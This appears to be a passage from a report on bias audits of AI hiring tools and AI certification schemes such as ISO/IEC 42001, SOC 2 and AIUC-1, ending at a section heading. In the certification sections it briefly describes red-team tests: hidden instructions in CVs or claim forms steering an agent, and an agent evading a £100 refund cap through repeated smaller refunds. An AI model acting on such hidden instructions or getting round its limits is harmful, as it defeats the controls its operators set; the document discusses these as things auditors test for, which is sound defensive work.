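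### Four published audits

The four audits below use different kinds of data. The ratios are for the categories that the law requires.

| | Morgan Stanley | Eightfold's matching model | Eightfold's AI Interviewer | PwC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | BLDS | BABL AI | BABL AI | Not named |
| Date | July 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Data | One employer's, 956,931 applications | Pooled across employers | Real interviews for sex, simulated ones for race | One employer's, 95,715 records |
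| Race unknown | 47% | About 85% | None, since the candidates were simulated | Not stated |
| Lowest ratio | 0.87 (White women) | 0.88 (Asian women and White men) | 0.94 (Native American men and Pacific Islander women) | 0.81 (Asian applicants) |

The investment bank Morgan Stanley uses a model from the software company Eightfold to score how well a CV matches a job description. *Bias Audit of Morgan Stanley’s Use of Eightfold Model for Scoring Applicants* (2025), by the statistical consultancy BLDS, covers a year of applications. BLDS found no ratio below 0.8 and concluded that the bank's use of the model has no disparate impact on "any protected group".

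That conclusion is broader than the evidence. BLDS calculated no ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, who were each well under 2 per cent of the total, because a tiny group with a high rate could become the benchmark for every other group. That is a good reason not to use them as the benchmark, but an auditor can still calculate their ratios. Of the 525 Native American women, 31.0 per cent scored above the median, compared with 39.3 per cent of Asian men, the highest-scoring group, which gives a ratio of 0.79. With so few people, the true ratio could be above or below 0.8, but a reader of the summary would not know that any group was close to 0.8.

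BLDS also disagrees with the city's use of a single median score for all applicants. Scores differ widely between jobs, so a group that applies mainly for low-scoring jobs looks worse even if the model treats everyone alike within each job. When BLDS used a separate median for each job, the lowest ratio rose from 0.869 to 0.924.

Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports an audit of the company's matching model on pooled data from 2024 and 2025. Asian applicants had the lowest scoring rate of any racial group in the pool, but the highest at Morgan Stanley. Women did slightly better than men in the pool, but slightly worse at the bank. The applicants, the jobs and perhaps the version of the model differed, so both audits may be correct. But someone applying to one employer can learn little from a ratio pooled across many.

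The two audits also define the scoring rate differently. Eightfold's scores come in half-star steps, so many applicants tie at the median. BLDS followed the city's wording and counted only applicants *above* the median, which gave rates of 31 to 39 per cent. The pooled audit counted everyone *at or above* it, which gave rates of 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. Higher rates tend to produce ratios closer to 1. For example, a ten-point gap between two groups gives a ratio of 0.75 when the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, but 0.86 when they are 70 and 60 per cent.

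The third audit, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), concerns a tool that interviews candidates by voice and scores the transcript. Eightfold had too few real interviews with candidates whose race was known, so it had a language model play candidates with personas such as "anxious" and "evasive". Only the simulated candidates' names indicated their race. The seven racial groups had 238 interviews each, and their ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1. These results suggest that names have little effect on scores, but they provide no evidence about accents, which could affect both the transcription and the score. BABL AI also warns that real interviews may differ from the simulated ones. For sex, Eightfold used real interviews with 1,250 men and 395 women and got a ratio of 0.99, but the sex of another 1,235 candidates was unknown.

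Eightfold ran the tests in both of BABL AI's audits. For the AI Interviewer, BABL AI interviewed staff, watched selected procedures and inspected samples of the data. It then gave an opinion, with reasonable assurance, that the testing and results met its criteria. This opinion is a public, formal conclusion about a substantive bias test, which no Big Four firm appears to have issued. BABL AI's criteria require a company to justify any ratio below 0.8, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 could pass if the company's explanation was convincing.

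PwC appears in the public record as a client, having hired an outside auditor, which it does not name, before introducing a new hiring tool (PwC, 2026). Of the Asian applicants in the data, 70 per cent passed, compared with 86 per cent of White applicants. The ratio of 0.81 is just above the benchmark. The gap looks worse in the rejection rates, because Asian applicants failed more than twice as often as White applicants (30 per cent against 14). If Asian applicants had passed at the same rate as White applicants, about 6,600 more of them would have passed. Differences in qualifications might explain the gap, but the published summary contains no analysis of its cause.

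PwC says it used its own past applications for this audit because it had not yet deployed the tool. It does not say whether the new tool or an earlier process decided which of those applications passed. If the earlier process did, the ratios describe the results of that process rather than the tool's.

### Patterns across 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. The three busiest auditors were Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, none of which is an accountancy firm. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 per cent used test data, and the type was unclear in the rest.

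Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In one case, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. In another, every group in the data had the same selection rate.

Just over half of the audits (53 per cent) contained at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. In an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, 96 per cent of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53 per cent. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, and many audits omit small groups, so this calculation is only a rough illustration.

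Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a group's selection rate. If *s* people from a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the true rate lies between these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

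Suppose an audit shows that a tool selected 48 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.96, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 48/150, or 32 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.31. Across the published audits, 70 per cent of ratios could have been below 0.8 if applicants with missing data were counted in the least favourable way.

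The 70 per cent figure assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely, as the researchers acknowledge. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent. Auditors could narrow the range with little effort, because the employer knows how many people of unknown sex or race it selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for these applicants, which the law does not require.

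Some audits also pool data from several employers. This may be lawful, but a reader usually can't tell how much of a pooled audit reflects the employer that posted it. DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer posted, used nationwide data from several employers that had bought HireVue's video-interview assessment. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted for HireVue tools.

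The audits do not apply even the basic formula consistently. An impact ratio compares a group with the most-selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because DCI's method of combining data sometimes used a different group as the baseline.

### Absent audits and weak enforcement

The published audits cover very few employers. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies, although more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants. This gap is very wide, though it overstates the problem because not all of that software makes decisions.

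For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with nothing on its website may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring its obligations.

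New York's law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can therefore argue that it needs no audit. Even companies that publish audits avoid conceding that the law applies. PwC "reserves all rights" to say that the law does not cover its tool, and BABL AI takes no position on whether the law covers Eightfold's.

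Employers who expect a bad ratio have a reason to decide they are exempt. The published ratios may therefore be better than those of hiring tools in general, though nobody knows by how much.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), and the interviews suggest other reasons for the shortage. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that vague rules would let less scrupulous firms choose flattering data. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that many employers don't record applicants' race and sex, and that the city relied on complaints to find violations. Few applicants can complain about a tool when they don't know an employer has used it.

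The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In results published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential breaches, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). That difference is too large to blame on borderline cases. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city department that enforces the law had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit.

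The department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By November 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new data-analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, but its warning covers all of the department's work, most of which has nothing to do with hiring. It is therefore too early to say that Local Law 144 has become harder to ignore.

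### Fuller audits before the law

Some companies had commissioned broader audits before New York required any. The best documented is a "cooperative audit" of pymetrics, which sells recruitment games. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) describes how pymetrics builds a model for a job by having an employer's top performers play the games and comparing their results with a baseline sample. Pymetrics promised that its models would satisfy the four-fifths rule before clients used them.

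In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), researchers from Northeastern University examined whether the software worked as promised. With access to the source code, they looked for ways that a mistake or deliberate tampering could defeat the fairness check. An auditor would call part of this a test of controls. They found that pymetrics had implemented the check as it claimed, but they did not establish that the games predict job performance. Pymetrics paid for the audit and its staff co-wrote the paper, so the work was less independent than an ordinary academic study, although the paper disclosed the arrangement.

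ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, audited HireVue by considering how one of its assessments for early-career applicants might harm the people with a stake in it. This approach can identify problems that New York's tables leave out, such as how a tool treats accents. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness. Critics objected that ORCAA had examined only one use and that HireVue's publicity made the result sound much more general.

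BNH.AI, a law firm founded by a lawyer and a data scientist, audited a language model instead of a hiring tool. A language model does not select candidates by itself, so the auditor must choose a task and define a good outcome before calculating a selection rate.

These audits covered questions that New York's law leaves out, but each client decided whether to commission one and how much to cooperate. None includes a table that readers could compare with a competitor's.

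### What the ratios leave out

Critics mainly object that an impact ratio does not measure whether a tool works. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group. During the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's consultation, a commenter said that ratios alone would give "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results". The commenter argued that an audit should also consider validity, meaning whether the scores measure what the job requires. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. Such errors would not worsen the tool's impact ratios if they affected every group equally.

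The law also covers only sex and race. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled EEOC allegations that it used software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An audit that met New York's requirements could have missed this. Disability bias is harder to test for, because applicants often don't disclose disabilities, and disabilities differ so much that one average would mean little. Industry lobbying helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the rules, according to the study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues.

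Auditors may test more than the law requires, but few do. BABL AI's audit of the AI Interviewer also compares candidates by age. Those under 40 had a ratio of 0.90 against older ones, though Eightfold inferred the ages. The report lists disability, religion and six other categories under a heading for what the analysis "covered", but it gives no results for them and elsewhere puts them out of scope, so the heading is probably a mistake.

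The law also does not require resilience testing. The auditor counts outcomes for past applicants and does not have to test how the tool responds to a reworded CV, a repeated interview or an instruction hidden in white text. A supplier can update its model the day after an audit, and the employer may still rely on the old results for a year. A ratio for one tool also does not measure bias across a recruitment process with several stages, because small gaps between groups can multiply from one stage to the next.

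Defenders reply that the law was only meant to set a minimum. The rule lists what an audit must contain "at a minimum", and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas sells software for these audits, also describe the requirements as a minimum set of tests in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. BABL AI goes beyond that minimum by assessing who is responsible for bias at the audited company and how the company ranks its risks. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* explains that purely mathematical views of bias are not enough to prevent discrimination.

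These audits are only partly comparable, because two auditors can treat ties at the median differently, choose different comparison groups and pool different employers' data, yet report ratios that look alike. Companies also overstate the results. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which Standard Chartered has posted for applicants, says that the annual audit ensures the tools are "legally compliant". No such audit can establish that, because the city's law sets no pass mark and discrimination law covers much more than sex and race.

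The defenders' argument about publicity is stronger. BLDS had to publish the rate for Native American women, so readers can calculate the ratio it left out, and they can see from the rates PwC had to publish how often Asian applicants failed. Outsiders cannot check the bias tests in Singapore this way, although some of those tests were better designed. The simplest improvement would be to add to the existing tables, starting with the selection rate for people whose race or sex is unknown and the results at the employer's actual cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues also want a central archive, because some employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address.

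### Laws elsewhere

New York's requirement remains unusual. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) called it the most developed audit mandate in this field. Illinois amended its human rights law, effective January 2026, to prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to tell people when they use it, but did not require an outside bias audit (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits of their compliance with the act, which covers much more than bias. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires their developers to examine training data for possible bias, but it generally lets developers assess their own compliance.

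## What certification schemes test

New York's law produces published figures for one kind of tool. Certification schemes cover almost any use of AI, but outsiders usually see only a badge on the supplier's website. A supplier may hold several. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, reports having an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Of the three, only AIUC-1 requires an outsider to test what the AI does.

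| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIC4 (Germany) | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over an information system | An AI service sold through the cloud | A particular AI agent |
| Who tests the AI's outputs | The company, by its own methods | Nobody has to | The provider, with an auditor checking | AIUC, the company behind the standard |
| Bias | Part of the company's own impact assessment | No specific test | The provider must assess it | One of several harmful outputs to test for |
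| Frequency | Yearly checks in a three-year cycle | Usually yearly | Depends on the report | Tests every quarter, audit every year |

### ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 assessment is a large-scale test of an organisation's controls over its AI work. The assessor reads the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the records of management reviews, then interviews staff and samples documents to see whether people follow the procedures.

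The standard requires the company to decide how it will check its AI systems and to document those checks, but the company chooses the tests and the pass mark. Suppose one bank releases a new version of its chatbot if it gets no more than 10 per cent of 200 test questions wrong, while another sets the limit at 1 per cent. The assessor may ask the first bank to justify its limit, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. If both banks follow their procedures, both can be certified, and a customer cannot tell from the certificates which chatbot makes more mistakes.

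Certifiers need accreditation if they want their certificates to be officially recognised. ISO/IEC (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Schellman, an American accountancy firm that specialises in cybersecurity, was the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by ANAB, a US accreditation body. BSI holds three accreditations for the same standard. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that the accountancy firm Aprio gained one in July 2026. Accreditation is evidence that a certifier can audit a management system competently, but not evidence about any client's model.

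A company that wants an outsider to attack its AI has to buy that test separately from certification. The certification company LRQA sells penetration tests of AI systems, in which testers try hostile prompts, inputs designed to fool the model and abuse of the software interface. It offers the results as evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 audits. A test report gives an assessor better evidence than a policy document does, but the certificate looks the same as one issued without a test.

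### SOC 2 and its proposed revision

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant reports on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

For the bank's chatbot, the accountant might list everyone who can change its standing instructions, take a sample of 25 changes and check that an authorised person approved each one. This check matters because a careless change could make every answer worse, but the accountant can finish it without asking the chatbot a question. The category closest to answer quality is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. Accuracy has an obvious meaning for payroll software, but someone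 first has to define it for a chatbot, and many companies leave this category out.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) has proposed new SOC 2 criteria that mention AI directly. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists additions on AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned data, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier.

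The additions are "points of focus", which in the existing criteria are guidance on what a control might need to address, not separate requirements. For the point on manipulated prompts, an accountant would probably look for a safeguard such as an input filter and check that it was switched on all year. The accountant might also do a small amount of direct testing by sending the filter a few hostile prompts. Bias is not on the list. A company could treat it as a risk of automated decisions, but Umesh does not mention any requirement to compare results between groups.

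A second proposal concerns the part of the report in which a company describes its own system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This description matters for AI because it sets the boundary of the accountant's work. A company can leave a supplier's controls out of the examination if it discloses this. A bank that rents its chatbot's model could therefore have a clean report that covers its own servers and staff but none of the model supplier's controls. KPMG tells clients that AI may affect the system description, the risk assessment and the controls, and that accountants need to work out when AI is relevant to an examination.

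### Germany's criteria for AI cloud services

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a more technical set of criteria, called AIC4, in 2021. It applies to AI services sold through the cloud and builds on the office's older criteria for cloud security. An auditor examines the provider under ISAE 3000.

AIC4 requires the provider to test how its model withstands manipulated inputs and to fix or manage the weaknesses it finds. The provider must also consider where bias could arise, measure it and act on the results. This goes further than SOC 2, because a provider that had never measured bias could not meet the AIC4 criteria. But the auditor verifies the tests only indirectly, by judging evidence from tests the provider runs. The criteria also predate the current generation of chatbots and agents, so an auditor must work out how to apply them to a system that writes free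 text or spends money.

### An AIUC-1 certification, step by step

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched it in 2025. AIUC reproduced the July 2026 version in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system. That version has 51 requirements in force. Most concern policies and safeguards, such as limits on the data an agent can reach or a plan for security breaches. Six require outsiders to test the agent, at least once a quarter:

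| Requirement | What the testers look for |
|---|---|
| B001 | Weakness to hostile prompts, altered inputs and malicious use of the agent's tools |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, offensive content, deception and bias |
| C011 | Answers outside the agent's purpose, such as political discussion |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs on the company's own list of risks |
| D002 | Hallucinations |
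| D004 | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions beyond the agent's remit |

The most detailed public account of a certification comes from ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes the process from the client's side, and Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes it from the auditor's. Both give a typical duration of four to eight weeks.

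The client first decides which agent to certify. Schellman says companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the client can decide what counts as one and which tools and data to include. The agent's abilities then determine which requirements apply. Limebear counts 130 detailed controls, half of them mandatory and half optional.

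AIUC's staff next compare the client's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard. The client closes the gaps, and Schellman says AIUC helps. This stage can change the agent itself, because the client may have to build a missing safeguard.

AIUC then tests the agent in production. Its submission gives the example of an agent that can issue refunds. The company shows that it has restricted the agent to approved tools, capped the value of its transactions and logged its actions. A tester then tries to make the agent pay a refund it should refuse. The configuration might show a cap of £100, but the tester has to try to extract £500 to find out whether the agent can get round it, perhaps by paying five refunds of £100.

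AIUC ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If an agent withstood all 417 attempts in one category, its true failure rate for similar attempts could still be as high as 0.7 per cent, or seven in every 1,000. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because many attacks in a test are variations on a few ideas. KPMG's agent faced more than 900 tests, under a sixth of ElevenLabs' total. KPMG does not explain the number, though a narrower agent may need fewer tests.

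Neither company has published a failure rate, and the six testing requirements do not set a number of trials or a pass mark. Limebear says the scheme produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, which suggests that an agent can fail some tests and still be certified. A summary of the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, in which AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani appears with a Schellman auditor, seems to describe a stricter standard, in which an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. A buyer can't tell from these statements whether a certified agent resisted every attack or 95 per cent of them. AIUC recommends that banks keep a record of acceptance criteria, results and remaining risks for important AI systems, but the public announcements of its own certificates contain none of these.

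In the last stage, an outside firm accredited by AIUC carries out the audit. BSI calls its part an "Operational Controls Audit" and says it covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, another of these firms, says the auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs. The auditor reports whether the agent conforms to the standard. Limebear says the auditor then decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says in its submission that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment. AIUC runs the scheme, so its version is more likely to be right.

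The client receives a certificate, a badge and a report containing the test results. The report, which is about 100 pages long according to the podcast's summary, is by far the most useful of the three. The certificate lasts 12 months, after which the auditor returns. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and may add new attacks as it updates the standard.

Quarterly tests have an advantage over a yearly audit because suppliers can change a model at any time. Under AIUC-1, the latest results should be no more than about three months old. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for these results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also ask whether a failed retest would suspend the certificate.

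AIUC-1 also comes closer than the other schemes to testing a whole system, since AIUC attacks the configured agent and not just its language model. But many companies build their own agents on a certified platform. ElevenLabs, one such platform, says its customers start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements already met. It says the Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified an agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. Relying on the platform's certification is sensible for shared safeguards such as encryption, but it works less well for behaviour, because each customer writes its own instructions and connects its own data. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates held by a provider do not show whether a particular use is properly configured. Immobiliare.it had its own agent tested, but a customer that only displayed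 ElevenLabs' badge would lack that evidence.

### How far AIUC-1 covers bias

AIUC-1's main requirements on bias are C003 and C010. C003 requires companies to prevent harmful outputs, including biased ones, and C010 includes bias among the things third parties must test for every quarter. As written, these requirements go further than most certificates, since neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 requires third-party testing for bias.

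The standard's details are less demanding. It divides its controls into those a company "should" carry out, such as filtering out biased statements, and those it "may" carry out, such as looking for discriminatory patterns and checking outputs for fairness. For the outside tests, AIUC-1 gives the example of ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, which researchers built to improve the detection of hate speech. ToxiGen can help a tester find out whether an agent produces or tolerates offensive remarks, but not whether it treats two customers differently.

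Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 200 identical requests, half under typically English names and half under typically Pakistani ones. The agent approves 90 of the first hundred and 70 of the second. Each reply is polite and each refund is within the agent's authority, so a tester who assessed the replies one at a time would find no harmful output or unauthorised action. The tester would find the gap of 20 percentage points only by comparing the two groups.

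A company could have that comparison made by putting unequal treatment on its own list of risks, which C012 would then require outsiders to test for every quarter. A buyer who cares about bias therefore has reason to ask for the list. In the public accounts, ElevenLabs does not name its 14 risk categories, and KPMG's examples of what AIUC tested include hallucinations, prompt injection and content safety but not bias. A voice agent may understand some accents worse than others, and ElevenLabs does not report whether its agents do.

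The standard also covers resilience narrowly. Its requirements cover deliberate attacks well, which matters a great deal for agents that can move money or read private records. But none of its six testing requirements mentions repeating a question to measure random variation, so an agent could resist every attack and still give customers different answers on different days. Nor do they mention checking how the agent performs when its data are incomplete.

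### The accountants' joint offering

The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in October 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combined assurance for AI agents. It pairs two existing products, a SOC 2 examination and an AIUC-1 certification.

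Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 lets each side do the work it knows. In the SOC 2 examination, an accountant tests controls over the company's information system and signs an opinion. For AIUC-1, an accredited auditor, which may be an accountancy firm, checks the controls around the agent, and AIUC attacks the agent and repeats the attacks each quarter. If the agent handles insurance claims, the accountant could find that only authorised staff can change its instructions, while AIUC could find that a customer can change its behaviour by hiding a sentence in a claim form. Either finding alone would give a misleading picture of who controls the agent.

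The buyer should still read the two results separately. In a SOC 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on controls. That opinion does not cover whether the agent passed enough tests to earn AIUC's certificate of conformity with AIUC-1. The SOC 2 report also covers a period that has ended, while the quarterly tests continue.

The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering still spares accountants the liability of giving an opinion on a model. Many corporate buyers already request SOC 2 reports, so adding AIUC-1 may bring technical tests to companies that would never have commissioned them. It is too early to know how many companies will buy both.

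### Conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance on certified agents. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important issue in the scheme and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business, and AIUC would also lose the chance to insure them.

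AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company the opposite incentive, because it loses money if a certified agent causes harm. The argument has some force. An ordinary auditor may never hear about a failure at a client, whereas an insurer receives the claim, and AIUC would learn from a series of claims which tests it should have run.

But the incentive is weaker than it sounds, because an insurer can profit from a risky agent by charging more for it. If AIUC expected an agent to cause £50,000 of claims a year, it could still profit by charging a premium of £80,000. According to the podcast's summary, the insurance also runs through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, so other underwriters may bear part of the losses. AIUC pays no claims on certified agents whose companies don't buy the insurance. The incentive is probably weakest for bias. A company notices when an agent pays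 out £10,000 by mistake, but a customer who gets a slightly worse offer because of her name is unlikely to know, let alone claim.

A second conflict arises before the tests begin. If AIUC helps a client close its gaps, as Schellman describes, it then tests safeguards it helped design. Schellman presents itself only as an assessor, with no consulting work to protect. Its chief executive, Desai, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. That is a good rule, although Desai's firm gains from it. Desai calls the joint offering a promising step and does not apply the rule to AIUC.

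Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the client chooses and pays them. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. According to the podcast, AIUC-1 cannot be weakened this way because the agent has to pass the technical tests. That protects the testing, which AIUC runs, but not the auditor's review of documents and code. Sensiba tells clients that they will work with an accredited auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. Auditors normally point out gaps, but it would not be normal for them to write a missing policy and then approve it. Sensiba does not say that it does this.

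Some certified companies also have a role in the scheme. ElevenLabs helps shape the requirements for voice agents, KPMG has joined AIUC's consortium of security leaders, and Fieldguide sells software that auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits. Practitioners' knowledge probably improves the standard, and standards bodies everywhere rely on it. But the requirements may settle at a level the contributors already meet.

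The older schemes rely on outside rules to manage conflicts of interest. A certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 must follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars it from consulting on management systems, and a national accreditation body checks on it. LRQA's penetration tests are not obviously this kind of consulting, but an LRQA assessor who relied on them would be judging a colleague's work. Accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations must meet their profession's independence rules. AIUC, rather than an outside body, accredits AIUC-1's auditors, although accountancy firms that do this work remain bound by their profession's rules.

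AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and that banks should be free to use equivalent methods from other providers. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance firms or test methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed an attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it.

AIUC-1 already allows a partial remedy. It requires testing by expert third parties with a record of their independence, and does not reserve the work for AIUC. AIUC could accredit competing testers as it accredits auditors, and have a second firm repeat some of the tests before it issues a certificate or sells an insurance policy.

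## Experiments on what these tests can detect

Researchers have run experiments on the methods that audit firms use, including altered CVs, human review and LLM judges. None of them examined a firm's own work. The experiments show what a method can miss, but whether PwC or AIDX missed it depends on how each firm designed its test.

### Bias that appears only in realistic prompts

A common bias test sends a language model the same CV under different names and compares the decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this test with plain prompts and then with prompts closer to those an employer would use. They took real CVs from IT workers, added names that suggested the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions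 not to discriminate. The realistic prompts also gave the employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent.

| Prompt | Models | Gap between Black and White candidates' interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Four open-weight models | About 2 points or less |
| With Meta's company details | The same four | Up to 11 points |
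| With Meta's details, yes/no answer only | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | The same three | None measurable |
| The same, with the top-10-per-cent limit | The same, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The gap returned |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself contributed to the gap, but deleting it left the gap about the same. The wording of the instruction against discrimination also affected its size. The largest gap was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and about 15 for some single combinations of model, company and instruction.

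Removing names does not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so the researchers needed another way to show that race was responsible. They had a separate set of invented texts about Black and White people, and compared the model's average activations for the two groups. The difference between the averages gives a direction *u* (scaled to length 1) that tracks race inside the model. They then edited each activation *v* while the model read the CVs:

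edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u

The value *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about Black people average 3 along this direction and texts about White people average 1, the edit sets every CV to 2. The edit sharply reduced the college gap, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race. It also brought the gaps in the other realistic settings below 2.5 points. However, the edit requires white-box access, which a bank that rents its model cannot provide.

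The experiment gives strong reason to doubt that a model's results on bare prompts will hold when an employer uses it. This concern applies more to a certified platform whose customers each add their own instructions and company details than to New York audits of past applicants or AIDX's test at JobStreet, which used real advertisements and a copy of the live system.

Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, compared only two races and two sexes, and used models that suppliers have since replaced. The nearest update, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), has a different design and covers 14 models, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no racial gap. The 2023 model also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas models from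 2024 onwards favoured women or neither sex. The 2026 model could have shown no racial gap because it was better or because the prompt did not bring the bias out. Either way, an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next, because even the direction of the bias can change.

### Human reviewers and biased advice

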